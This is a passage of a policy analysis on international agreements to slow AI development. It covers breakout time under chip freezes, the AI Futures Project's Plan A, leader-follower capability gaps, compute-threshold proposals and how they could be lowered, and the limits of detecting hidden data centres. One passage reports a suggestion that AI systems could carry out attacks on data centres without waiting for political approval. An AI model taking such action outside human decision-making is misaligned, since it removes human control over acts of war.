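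Full inspection of declared chips could have much the same effect as a freeze. In Gan's model, the follower's secret research speeds up as its total chip stock grows, but inspectors would be watching most of those chips. A secret programme would have to rely on hidden chips, and if it couldn't add to them, it would gain nothing from a boom in ordinary data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. Gan's follower does as much research of its own as the leader could with 1.7% of the leader's compute. If the leader had about 70% of the world's compute, roughly the share that American companies own, that would be 1.2% of the world's total, a little over twice the estimate for a secret Chinese project.

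However, counting chips can't detect better methods. Gan's model has no separate term for them, but they can count as extra chips, as in the simple breakout formula. The result then depends on the growth of effective research compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of methods). The table shows when cooperation would end at different growth rates. Gan calculated the dates for 4× and 16×, and the others come from solving the same equations with the same six-month lead and 12-month starting window.

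| Growth of effective research compute a year | One way it could arise | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | Chips frozen, methods improve at the slow rate for constant compute | about 38, if the pause lasts that long |
| 2.5× | Chip stock grows as fast as recent sales, methods frozen | about 27 |
| 3× | Chips frozen, methods improve 3× a year | about 23 |
| 4× | Gan's main example | 18.9 |
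| 10× | Chips frozen, methods improve at the central rate for catch-up progress | about 13 |
| 16× | Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

The row for 10× is probably too pessimistic, because part of catch-up progress comes from imitating stronger models, which Gan's diffusion term already covers. But the table shows that a chip freeze alone would prolong cooperation only to a limited extent. If methods improved 3× a year, cooperation would end about four months later than in the main example.

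Secrecy makes this worse because the other country wouldn't know how far its response window had shrunk. Two years into a chip freeze, its inspectors might have counted every chip correctly and still believe the country had a year or more to respond. If the follower had secretly been improving its methods 3× a year, the country would have less than seven months, and the monitoring both countries had agreed to pay for would no longer deter a breakout. To be safe, they would have to assume some secret progress from the start and pay for more monitoring than the visible evidence justified.

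If an agreement capped compute but left research legal, better methods and data would keep advancing the frontier. A follower would then have further to go than in Gan's model, but it would also have more to copy. Both countries would get closer to whatever capability they feared, even if neither cheated.

Advocates of a slowdown disagree about whether to limit chips or methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* favours building more chips and holding back algorithms, because guards can keep chips away from a secret project, while algorithms leak. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter proposes the reverse, tightly limiting chip supply while methods progress slowly, and guesses that this would leave 15 to 30 years before superintelligence in many scenarios. The guess does not cover how long two rivals would keep paying for inspections. Even at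 the slow rate of 1.9× a year, Gan's condition fails after a little over three years unless monitoring gets cheaper or cooperation becomes more valuable.

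## When other states keep advancing

In Gan's model, a successful breakout gives a state strategic control because everyone else has stopped. If other states keep advancing, the same breakout produces an AI model that they surpassed long ago. The value of the latent option then depends on how the state plans to use it.

Some capabilities are dangerous at a fixed level. An AI that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon remains dangerous even when better AIs exist. Other capabilities mainly benefit whoever is ahead. An AI that trades shares or directs air defences has to beat the AI on the other side, so last year's best model may be worth little. Hacking involves both kinds of capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reproducing a known software flaw, which a model either can or can't do reliably. But attacking a defended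 network also depends on speed and on adapting to the defenders.

As costs fall, a state that renounced frontier AI eventually regains the full value of any capability that only requires reaching a fixed level. It regains only part of the value of a capability that depends on being ahead of other states, because cheaper methods also help the states that never stopped advancing.

### The same progress helps leaders and followers

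Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. Hardware turns money into compute, and algorithms turn compute into performance:

performance = algorithms(hardware(money))

When either improves, reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Either improvement also raises the performance a given sum can buy, which they call the performance effect. The developers with the most money therefore discover new capabilities first, and smaller ones reach them later.

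Suppose a renouncing state could put 10²⁵ FLOP into a training run and a leading state 10²⁷, and the compute needed for any given capability falls threefold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today comes within the renouncing state's reach after 2.1 years. By then the leading state can train a model that would take 10²⁸ FLOP today. It still has a hundred times as much compute, so the renouncing state needs another 4.2 years to reach what the leader can do then. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, this lag would be two years. If it fell threefold but the leader also expanded its compute 2.5× a year, then after three years the lag would have grown to 6.7 years.

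Pilz and colleagues note that real lags can be longer because leading companies keep some of their best methods secret, or shorter because released weights let followers skip training. Some dangerous capabilities may also need little compute from the start. Models similar to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might one day help design biological weapons. An early version of AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundredth of the smallest run that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict to approved methods.

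The lag gives the leaders time to prepare. They can use their better models to find and repair software flaws before followers have models that can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. A worldwide halt would remove much of this defensive advantage, because followers would still catch up with the agreed level but nobody would have better models to build defences with.

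### Whether the leader's advantage shrinks

Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to lose their advantage when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute can now improve accuracy only slightly. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models face a similar limit. Their "meek" models are those that developers train on a small, fixed budget.

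They start from an estimate of how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls with effective compute C (FLOP adjusted for better methods):

loss = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Two developers each begin with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4× a year and methods that improve 2.8×, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9× a year. The leader also spends 3.6 times as much money each year, so its effective compute grows 14×. The difference in loss after t years is

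gap = 1,070 × [(3.9ᵗ × 10²⁰)^−0.155 − (14ᵗ × 10²⁰)^−0.155]

With these numbers, the gap peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten. By then the leader is spending about $340 million on training, while the meek developer is still spending $1,000.

The timing depends on the exponent, and an older estimate of 0.057 delays the peak to roughly a decade after the start. The result also assumes the meek developer can keep buying better hardware. If a state's chip stock were frozen, only its methods would improve, and the gap after ten years would be 0.16 instead of 0.09.

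A more serious limitation is that the argument assumes both developers learn to predict the same fixed body of text. As models get better at predicting it, there is less left for them to learn. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds when models learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, as today's reasoning models do. They also expect exceptions in competitive settings, where a tiny difference in skill can decide who wins.

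Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best models in a fixed price range of $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly approached the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But these prices reflect the cost of running a model, not training it. When the researchers used the number of parameters as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap stayed constant or grew.

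### How the measure decides the answer

A year later, a paper from the same group showed that the conclusion depends on how one measures performance. In the example above, the difference in loss shrinks after the fourth year, but the ratio of the follower's avoidable loss (the part above 1.7) to the leader's keeps growing. It is about 2 in the fourth year and about 7 after ten years.

Such ratios matter for long tasks. Fogelson and colleagues use a simple model in which a task has n steps and fails if any step goes wrong, so the chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the error rate per step. Suppose a follower's model makes errors in 1% of steps and the leader's in 0.1%.

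| Steps in the task | Follower succeeds | Leader succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The two models look almost equal on short tasks, but the leader's model can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. If both keep improving, the follower's model will eventually do well on tasks of any given length, but by then the leader's model will be able to complete longer ones.

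Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, the gap always closes eventually, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than log(log C), an extremely slow-growing function of compute C. Convergence on a test scored from 0 to 100% is therefore weak evidence of who would win a contest. For example, any modern phone can beat the world chess champion, so extra compute no longer matters against people, but it can still matter against another computer.

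A state that renounced AI would therefore regain the ability to help a novice through a dangerous procedure with a fixed number of steps. It would probably still lag in open-ended work such as scientific research or military planning. The proof concerns only the long run, so the leader's advantage may grow for years before it shrinks, even on measures where it eventually disappears.

A state that renounced AI while its rivals kept advancing would have little hope of getting ahead through a secret project. It might still break its promise by resuming development, either to avoid falling further behind or because it wanted one particular weapon.

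### Plan A's moving frontier

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* uses the leaders' advantage to make cheating less rewarding. When the scenario was released in July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The scenario delays it from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the aim was steady progress every year.

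All new training stops for about six months in 2029, while the United States, China and other countries declare their chips. Legal development resumes in January 2030 and continues until a longer pause begins in 2035. During those years the participating countries try to get most of their progress from more computing power and little from better algorithms. Chips are easier to guard than ideas, so progress that depends on chips helps a hidden project least. Forethought reports that training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035.

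In the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million, ten times today's stock. Roughly half of the 200 million are used for AI research, so legal AI research has about 200 times as much computing power as the hidden project.

In a post on the open questions in its *Plan A* scenario, AI Futures Project considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes the explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If every tenfold cut has the same effect, the hidden project would be about 60 times slower than the legal developers, taking about five years to do what they do in a month. The ends of the interval give slowdowns of 18 and 120 times, while Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research gives a slowdown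 of only 14 times. All these figures treat the legal developers as a single project, which is reasonable only if they share their results.

The size of the hidden project is uncertain too. The plan's supplement on covert projects, quoted in a reader's comment under the same post, estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the group replied that this doesn't yet allow for later detection. Under the sixfold rule, a project of that size would be about 26 times slower than legal research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* also cites the supplement's estimate that inspectors would trace 98.5% of existing chips.

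Continued progress at the frontier therefore reduces the advantage a secret project can gain. Under an indefinite halt, even a much smaller project might eventually overtake everyone. But progress elsewhere doesn't stop a secret project from reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability, and may help it get there sooner if better methods leak. Plan A relies on defence here and foresees spending $100 trillion in the mid-2030s on protection against biological attacks, hacking and manipulation by AI. The group says it has yet to work out how to spend this money.

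### Publishing methods but withholding weights

Plan A would also make nearly all frontier research public, including code, experiments and algorithms. Anyone could rent computing in the research data centres and run experiments on the newest models. The consortium could forbid the use of methods it considered too dangerous, but everyone would already know about them.

Hidden projects could read the same publications. The plan's designers roughly guess that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this policy. Their guess falls to 47% if researchers worked inside guarded sites that released only edited reports, and to 14% if the researchers couldn't leave or communicate with anyone outside. They accept the extra leakage because they worry more about bad regulation than about hidden projects, and they hope to limit the damage by discovering fewer new algorithms.

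Openness would let independent scientists check whether a new model is safe, instead of relying on the company that built it. A METR employee writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this is hard today. METR's evaluators had to justify each piece of information they wanted to publish, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the companies' answers. The employee's friend compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Publishing everything would also give companies less reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors could copy them immediately.

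The same employee admits that the policy would destroy very valuable trade secrets and give up much of America's lead over China. If the agreement then collapsed, many more companies and countries could join the race. The AI Futures Project answers that by 2040 better verification and lie detectors would make everyone confident that no hidden project existed. But it also says that both technologies still need faster development, so its answer depends on inventions that may not arrive.

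Plan A otherwise favours openness, but it recommends keeping the weights of frontier models secret because a hidden project could use a sufficiently capable model to start its own intelligence explosion. In the version of the scenario without a slowdown, AI takes only two months to go from the level of top human experts to superintelligence. Users could also strip the safeguards from a released model and ask it to help design a biological weapon, which would be especially hard to defend against.

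Researchers would not be able to see the weights either. The data centres would limit outgoing information to about one megabyte per second and record all of it publicly. At that speed, copying a 550-gigabyte model would take more than six days. But ordinary customers could still use the models, so a hidden project could train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The group says it needs better ways to limit how much capability others can gain this way.

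### Larger runs make better methods easier to find

Plan A also requires holding back algorithmic progress while training runs grow a millionfold. Forethought doubts this would work, since larger runs make the advantage of a scale-dependent algorithm more obvious. Larger runs could also reveal useful methods that nobody can discover with today's computing power. Regulators would then have to keep developers from using improvements that even a mediocre experiment would reveal.

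In reply, the AI Futures Project suggests steering research towards such algorithms, because they help legal projects much more than hidden ones. If a new method's gain grows tenfold whenever compute grows 10,000-fold, a hidden project with 200 times less training compute would get only about a quarter of a legal developer's gain. Forethought's objection therefore applies more to the planned pace of progress than to the lead over hidden projects. Faster progress would still be a serious failure, because the plan is meant to leave time for safety research.

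### The danger of a larger chip stock

Tom Davidson raises a different problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The "dry tinder" is the stock of chips that Plan A would build while limiting what people do with them. Davidson calculates from the plan's figures that the world's AI computing would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, then another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that began in 2033 would run 25 times faster than one in 2030, and one that began in 2040 about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

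The shortest figure shouldn't be taken literally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many chips are available. But even two weeks would leave other governments far less time than the months in Gan's main example. A country that broke the agreement could also immediately use all the published algorithms that the consortium had forbidden. Plan A thus reduces the danger from hidden projects but increases the danger from declared data centres if their owner breaks the agreement.

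The plan's main protection is each country's threat to destroy the other's data centres. The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within America's reach. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. If one side cheated, its rival could stop the messages and bomb the data centres.

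Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and act within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would have to expect to lose its own. Under the plan, China would have a little more than half as much computing as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as many chips in storage, safe from attack. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave China much further behind. To prevent quick rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robot industry, which by then could be most of the physical economy.

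A third power would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of only China. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy them if Europe cheated, but China could instead join Europe in breaking the agreement. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without waiting for political approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then start a war.

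How much risk the extra data centres add depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented the explosion, the plan could create a new danger. Its designers accept that building more data centres makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious threat and both the inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable.

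Davidson, who is otherwise sympathetic to the plan, leans towards first freezing the growth of computing instead and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres and factories that had become valuable. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to hidden projects and that better algorithms may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale or on the special hardware of legal projects.

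The AI Futures Project concedes that limiting computing could be easier to enforce than its own Plan A, which aims to slow algorithmic progress by restricting large experiments. It also says that nobody knows how much these restrictions would slow the discovery of better methods. It accepts that if they have little effect, governments might have to limit the total amount of computing instead.

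## Revising thresholds as costs fall

A treaty that limits training compute or chips must set a numerical threshold. As costs fall, the same threshold permits more capable AI each year, so the parties must keep lowering it to hold capability constant. Published proposals start from very different thresholds, and lower thresholds are harder to enforce.

### Where the proposals set their limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four concentrate on inspection methods and leave the threshold open. The other four are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues.

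| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no limit given | 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | no limit given | no limit given | no limit given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
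| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The lowest ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, and stops new training well below the frontier. The highest starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimated compute for Grok 4, so it leaves room for models larger than today's and relies on licences to keep them safe.

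The limits on clusters determine how quickly someone could break the limits on training. At full speed, the largest cluster that *A Narrow Path* permits would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest under *Keep the Future Human* would need 116 days. Like breakout time, the time needed to reach a given capability shrinks as the compute it requires falls. If that compute fell tenfold a year, then after two years the *Narrow Path* cluster could reach in 12 days a capability that had initially taken 10²⁷ FLOP. The run would use 10²⁵ FLOP, only just enough to need a licence.

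Earlier proposals set lower thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list starting points for regulation of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest comes from a 2023 treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti also co-wrote, starts licensing at 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times higher. If the aim had been to hold capability at one level, the threshold should have fallen along with the compute needed to reach that level.

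### MIRI's numbers and the reasons for them

The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has the lowest ban threshold in the table, 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI estimates that a training run of that size would cost about a million dollars. The draft also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models.

MIRI's main reason for such a low cap is that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws estimate how accurately a larger model will predict text, but researchers can't reliably infer its practical abilities from that accuracy. The laws also assume that methods and data stay the same. Abilities can appear abruptly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, reports that early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI compares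 the world's position to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard.

MIRI also assumed that an agreement would take effect one or two years after it published the draft, by which time a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model. The low cap is meant to allow for some of that progress. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap by mid-2025, but arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

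MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble. The parties would be betting that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence with the methods known at signing, and that 10²² FLOP isn't enough with any better methods that someone develops illegally afterwards.

Existing models have a separate limit because many of their weights are public. Governments can't stop people from using these models, but they can stop large improvements. DeepSeek used about 9 × 10²³ FLOP of extra training, nine times the limit, to turn V3 into V3.2. If the compute needed for the same improvement fell threefold a year, it would be within the limit after two years. If it fell tenfold a year, that would take less than one year.

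The monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, since sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach it. Models trained with that much compute seemed harmless in 2025. By supervising training runs, inspectors would also learn how capable medium-sized models have become, and could adjust the limits accordingly.

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly because few private individuals own that many. Their definition also counts memory and the speed of connections between machines, to make it harder to combine small groups of chips into a large one. They expect the threshold may have to fall, for example to eight. But MIRI concedes that even 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

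Under the draft, an expert organisation called the Coalition Technical Body proposes changes to all these numbers. The United States and China sit on an Executive Council above it, and each can veto its decisions. In an emergency the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

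The margin of a cap is the number of FLOP that a dangerous capability takes today divided by the number the cap allows. Better methods use up the margin after

lifetime = log(margin) ÷ log(g) years

where g is again the yearly factor by which the FLOP needed fall. Cheaper chips don't change this.

| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed (g) | Lifetime with a 10-fold margin | With a 100-fold margin | With a 1,000-fold margin |
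|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | 10.8 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 50× | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

At the central estimate for catch-up progress, 10× a year, a hundredfold margin lasts two years, and each further factor of ten adds one more. In MIRI's draft, the threshold for the ban is 100 times the threshold for monitoring. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the day of signing would therefore take 10²² after 4.2 years at 3× a year, or after two years at 10×, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. The draft's ban on research is supposed to prevent this by keeping g low.

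Nobody knows MIRI's margin, but its statements imply a minimum. In 2025 it believed that frontier models weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. If that includes Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the margin was at least 500 with 2025 methods. If the agreement had then taken two years to come into force, and the compute needed for a given capability had fallen 3× a year, a margin of at least 56 would have remained, enough for another 3.7 years. At 10× a year, the minimum would have shrunk to five, enough for about eight months. The true margin could be much larger, since superintelligence may take far more compute than Grok 4 did.

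Lowering a FLOP cap doesn't lengthen breakout time, because a state that breaks the agreement ignores the cap. Only a limit on the chips it can use slows it down. In the earlier example, training the renounced model on 10,000 H100-equivalents took 116 days. Suppose the parties want this training to always take at least 30 days, or at least 60 if they are more cautious. The next table shows when they would have to tighten the limit on chips. The last column assumes the change takes 120 days to carry out, the time Scher and colleagues allow for states to initially move their chips into monitored facilities.

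| Combined yearly factor (methods × chip stock) | Training time reaches 60 days after | Reaches 30 days after | Latest decision to stay above 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.5 years | 5.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 1.9 | 12 months | 25 months | 21 months |
| 3 | 7 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 3.4 months | 7 months | 3 months |

To get from 30 days back to 116, the state would have to give up 74% of its chips, then 74% of the remainder each time the same interval passed. If it added no chips and methods improved 10× a year, its 10,000 chips would fall to 2,592 after seven months, 672 after 14 and 174 after 21. A government that had signed an agreement so that its people could keep using existing AI would hardly accept this for long.

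### Why national thresholds tend to rise

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" (ai-act-law.eu). The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

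The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. It can do so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that doesn't need a full vote of the European Parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends this process as a model for a worldwide agreement, because regulators need to move quickly.

The Commission has so far been slow to use this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the threshold as a leftover from 2023 that tens of models would soon cross. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed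 to one.

Most of the pressure is to raise such a threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give a median forecast that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306), compared with about 30 in April 2025. The number of new models above the threshold also grows every year in their forecast. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that goes into training, and divided this among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

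The forecast could be too low, because its database covers only notable models and so probably misses some. It could also be too high, because some of the models it counts may never be offered in Europe, and the Act wouldn't apply to them. When Kumar and Manning ran their method on the years 2020 to 2023, the actual numbers all fell within its 90% intervals, but they had used data from those years to build it.

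More models mean more work for regulators and more paperwork for companies that are no longer near the frontier. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its new powers took effect. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either hire more people and lighten the rules for less risky models, or exclude some models altogether. A threshold set relative to the largest training run would also keep the workload steady. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest, it would catch about 14 to 16 new ones a year.

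A state that renounces frontier AI has to keep lowering its compute threshold. Suppose two regulators both start at 10²⁵ FLOP. One raises its threshold in line with the largest training runs, which grow fourfold a year, while the other lowers its threshold to hold capability constant as the compute needed falls threefold a year. After three years, the first threshold is 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the second is 3.7 × 10²³, about 1,700 times lower. Under the EU's AI Act, the threshold is meant to reflect "the state of the art", so the EU's experience with updates is a poor guide to whether governments would keep tightening a limit.

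Heim and Koessler give arguments for lowering a threshold and for keeping or raising it. Better algorithms make a training run of a given size more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also let smaller companies and universities train capable models, so a lower threshold would burden many more of them. Cheaper hardware adds to that burden without making any given run more dangerous. If regulators learn that models just above the threshold are harmless, they should raise it. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as the fastest rate at which a threshold might have to fall, since society may also get better at defending itself. States that have agreed to hold capability at a fixed level can't use that argument to lower their limit more slowly, because they have promised to hold the level itself.

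### Ways to lower a limit

An expert body can act fastest. Heim and Koessler want regulators to review at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change. Scholefield and colleagues describe this as a call to revise the threshold that often, but a review can also leave it unchanged. If the FLOP needed to match a fixed capability fall 10× a year, they fall by about a third in two months, so a body that met this often could keep up.

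Getting revised thresholds accepted is difficult. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a veto from either the United States or China restores the old threshold after 30 days. The old threshold permits more capable AI every month, so a government that wants a looser agreement only has to block changes and wait. National rules can also disappear entirely. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and told the Secretary of Commerce to keep it up to date, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise a similar threshold, but the governor vetoed the bill.

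With a scheduled reduction, the parties would agree in advance that the limit falls by, say, a factor of three each year. A government could not loosen the agreement by blocking a decision, because the reduction would happen automatically. But the schedule may be wrong, and the error would grow each year. If the compute needed to match a given capability actually fell tenfold a year, the limit would be 3.3 times too high after one year and 37 times too high after three. If it fell only 1.9-fold a year, the limit would be almost four times stricter than necessary after three years. States would also know years ahead which chips they would have to declare, and Scher and colleagues warn that any staged approach gives states more opportunities to hide chips.

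A formula tied to measured progress would correct such errors, provided the parties could agree on the measurement. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3× to 60× a year for this progress, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to somewhere between 3.3 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²² after one year, and each government could find a respectable study to support the number it preferred. The agreement would also remove much of the evidence, because a halt would leave few new models to compare. Developers could use only approved methods in supervised runs, so those runs would provide little evidence about forbidden ones.

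Capability tests could fill part of this gap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats them as too unreliable to trigger a pause alone, but useful for checking where the threshold should be. The technical body's staff could, for example, train a model just below the limit every few months, using the best methods they know, and test what it can do. This would show directly what known methods can achieve below the limit, but the body would be doing some of the research the agreement forbids.

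The parties could also renegotiate the threshold. Miotti and Wasil proposed that treaty members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. A number that all governments have just approved has more authority than one set by a committee of experts. But if costs fall 10× a year, the 116 days in the example would have shrunk to 12 by the first annual meeting. Any government could also refuse to agree to a new threshold.

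A schedule supervised by an expert body looks most workable. The limit would fall by a factor of three each year by default. The body could speed this up if tests showed faster progress, but every council member would have to agree to slow it down, so anyone who wanted a looser limit would have to persuade the others. The schedule would work only as long as every major party preferred staying in the agreement to leaving it.

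The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed a similar problem by limiting both the type and the number of centrifuges. For ten years Iran could enrich uranium only with its oldest type, the IR-1, and with no more than 5,060 of them. It could test a few newer types, but without accumulating enriched uranium. Newer centrifuges enrich several times as fast, so a limit on number alone would have restricted enrichment less and less as Iran replaced its machines. The whitelist of approved training methods in the draft by Scher and colleagues has the same purpose. However, inspectors can see which centrifuges are installed, whereas an AI developer can switch to a better algorithm without changing any hardware.

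### What lower limits would cost ordinary users

Today's proposals mostly don't affect small developers, but they soon would if the limits were lowered to keep pace with fast progress. If MIRI's thresholds fell tenfold a year, after two years the ban would start at 10²² FLOP and monitoring at 10²⁰. A run at the ban threshold would then cost only about $10,000 at the prices behind MIRI's estimate. A single H100 performs 10²⁰ FLOP in 28 hours, and an early version of AlphaFold took about that much compute. Inspectors would have to approve each run of that size on site.

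Specialised scientific models would be among the first affected. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for biology generally use about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many developers.

Scher and colleagues would let the technical body exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even for training runs above the ban threshold. Exemptions protect these users but require more inspection, since someone has to check that a supposed medical model isn't general-purpose. Each exemption would also leave a group of engineers with experience of large training runs. As the limits fall, the technical body has to make more of these decisions, and either government can veto them too.

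### The lowest limit inspectors can enforce

A treaty can set its threshold at any number, but inspectors can't find hardware below a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the signs of a hidden data centre fade as it gets smaller. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 needs only air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

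In a test with satellite images, Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records also help less as facilities shrink. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

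The next table extends the 116-day example, in which the model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, to smaller hardware. It assumes that the chips themselves don't improve and that a home graphics card is a tenth as fast as an H100.

| Hardware | FLOP in 116 days | Enough at 3× a year after | Enough at 10× a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10²⁶ | already enough | already enough |
| 1,000 H100s | 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 1 year |
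| 100 H100s | 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 16 H100s | 1.6 × 10²³ | 5.9 years | 2.8 years |
| One home graphics card | 10²¹ | 10.5 years | 5 years |

The last row overstates what a rule-breaker could do, because a graphics card has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. But *The Closing Window* predicts that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single card were enough. It also describes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so lowering the threshold later wouldn't restore what the parties had lost.

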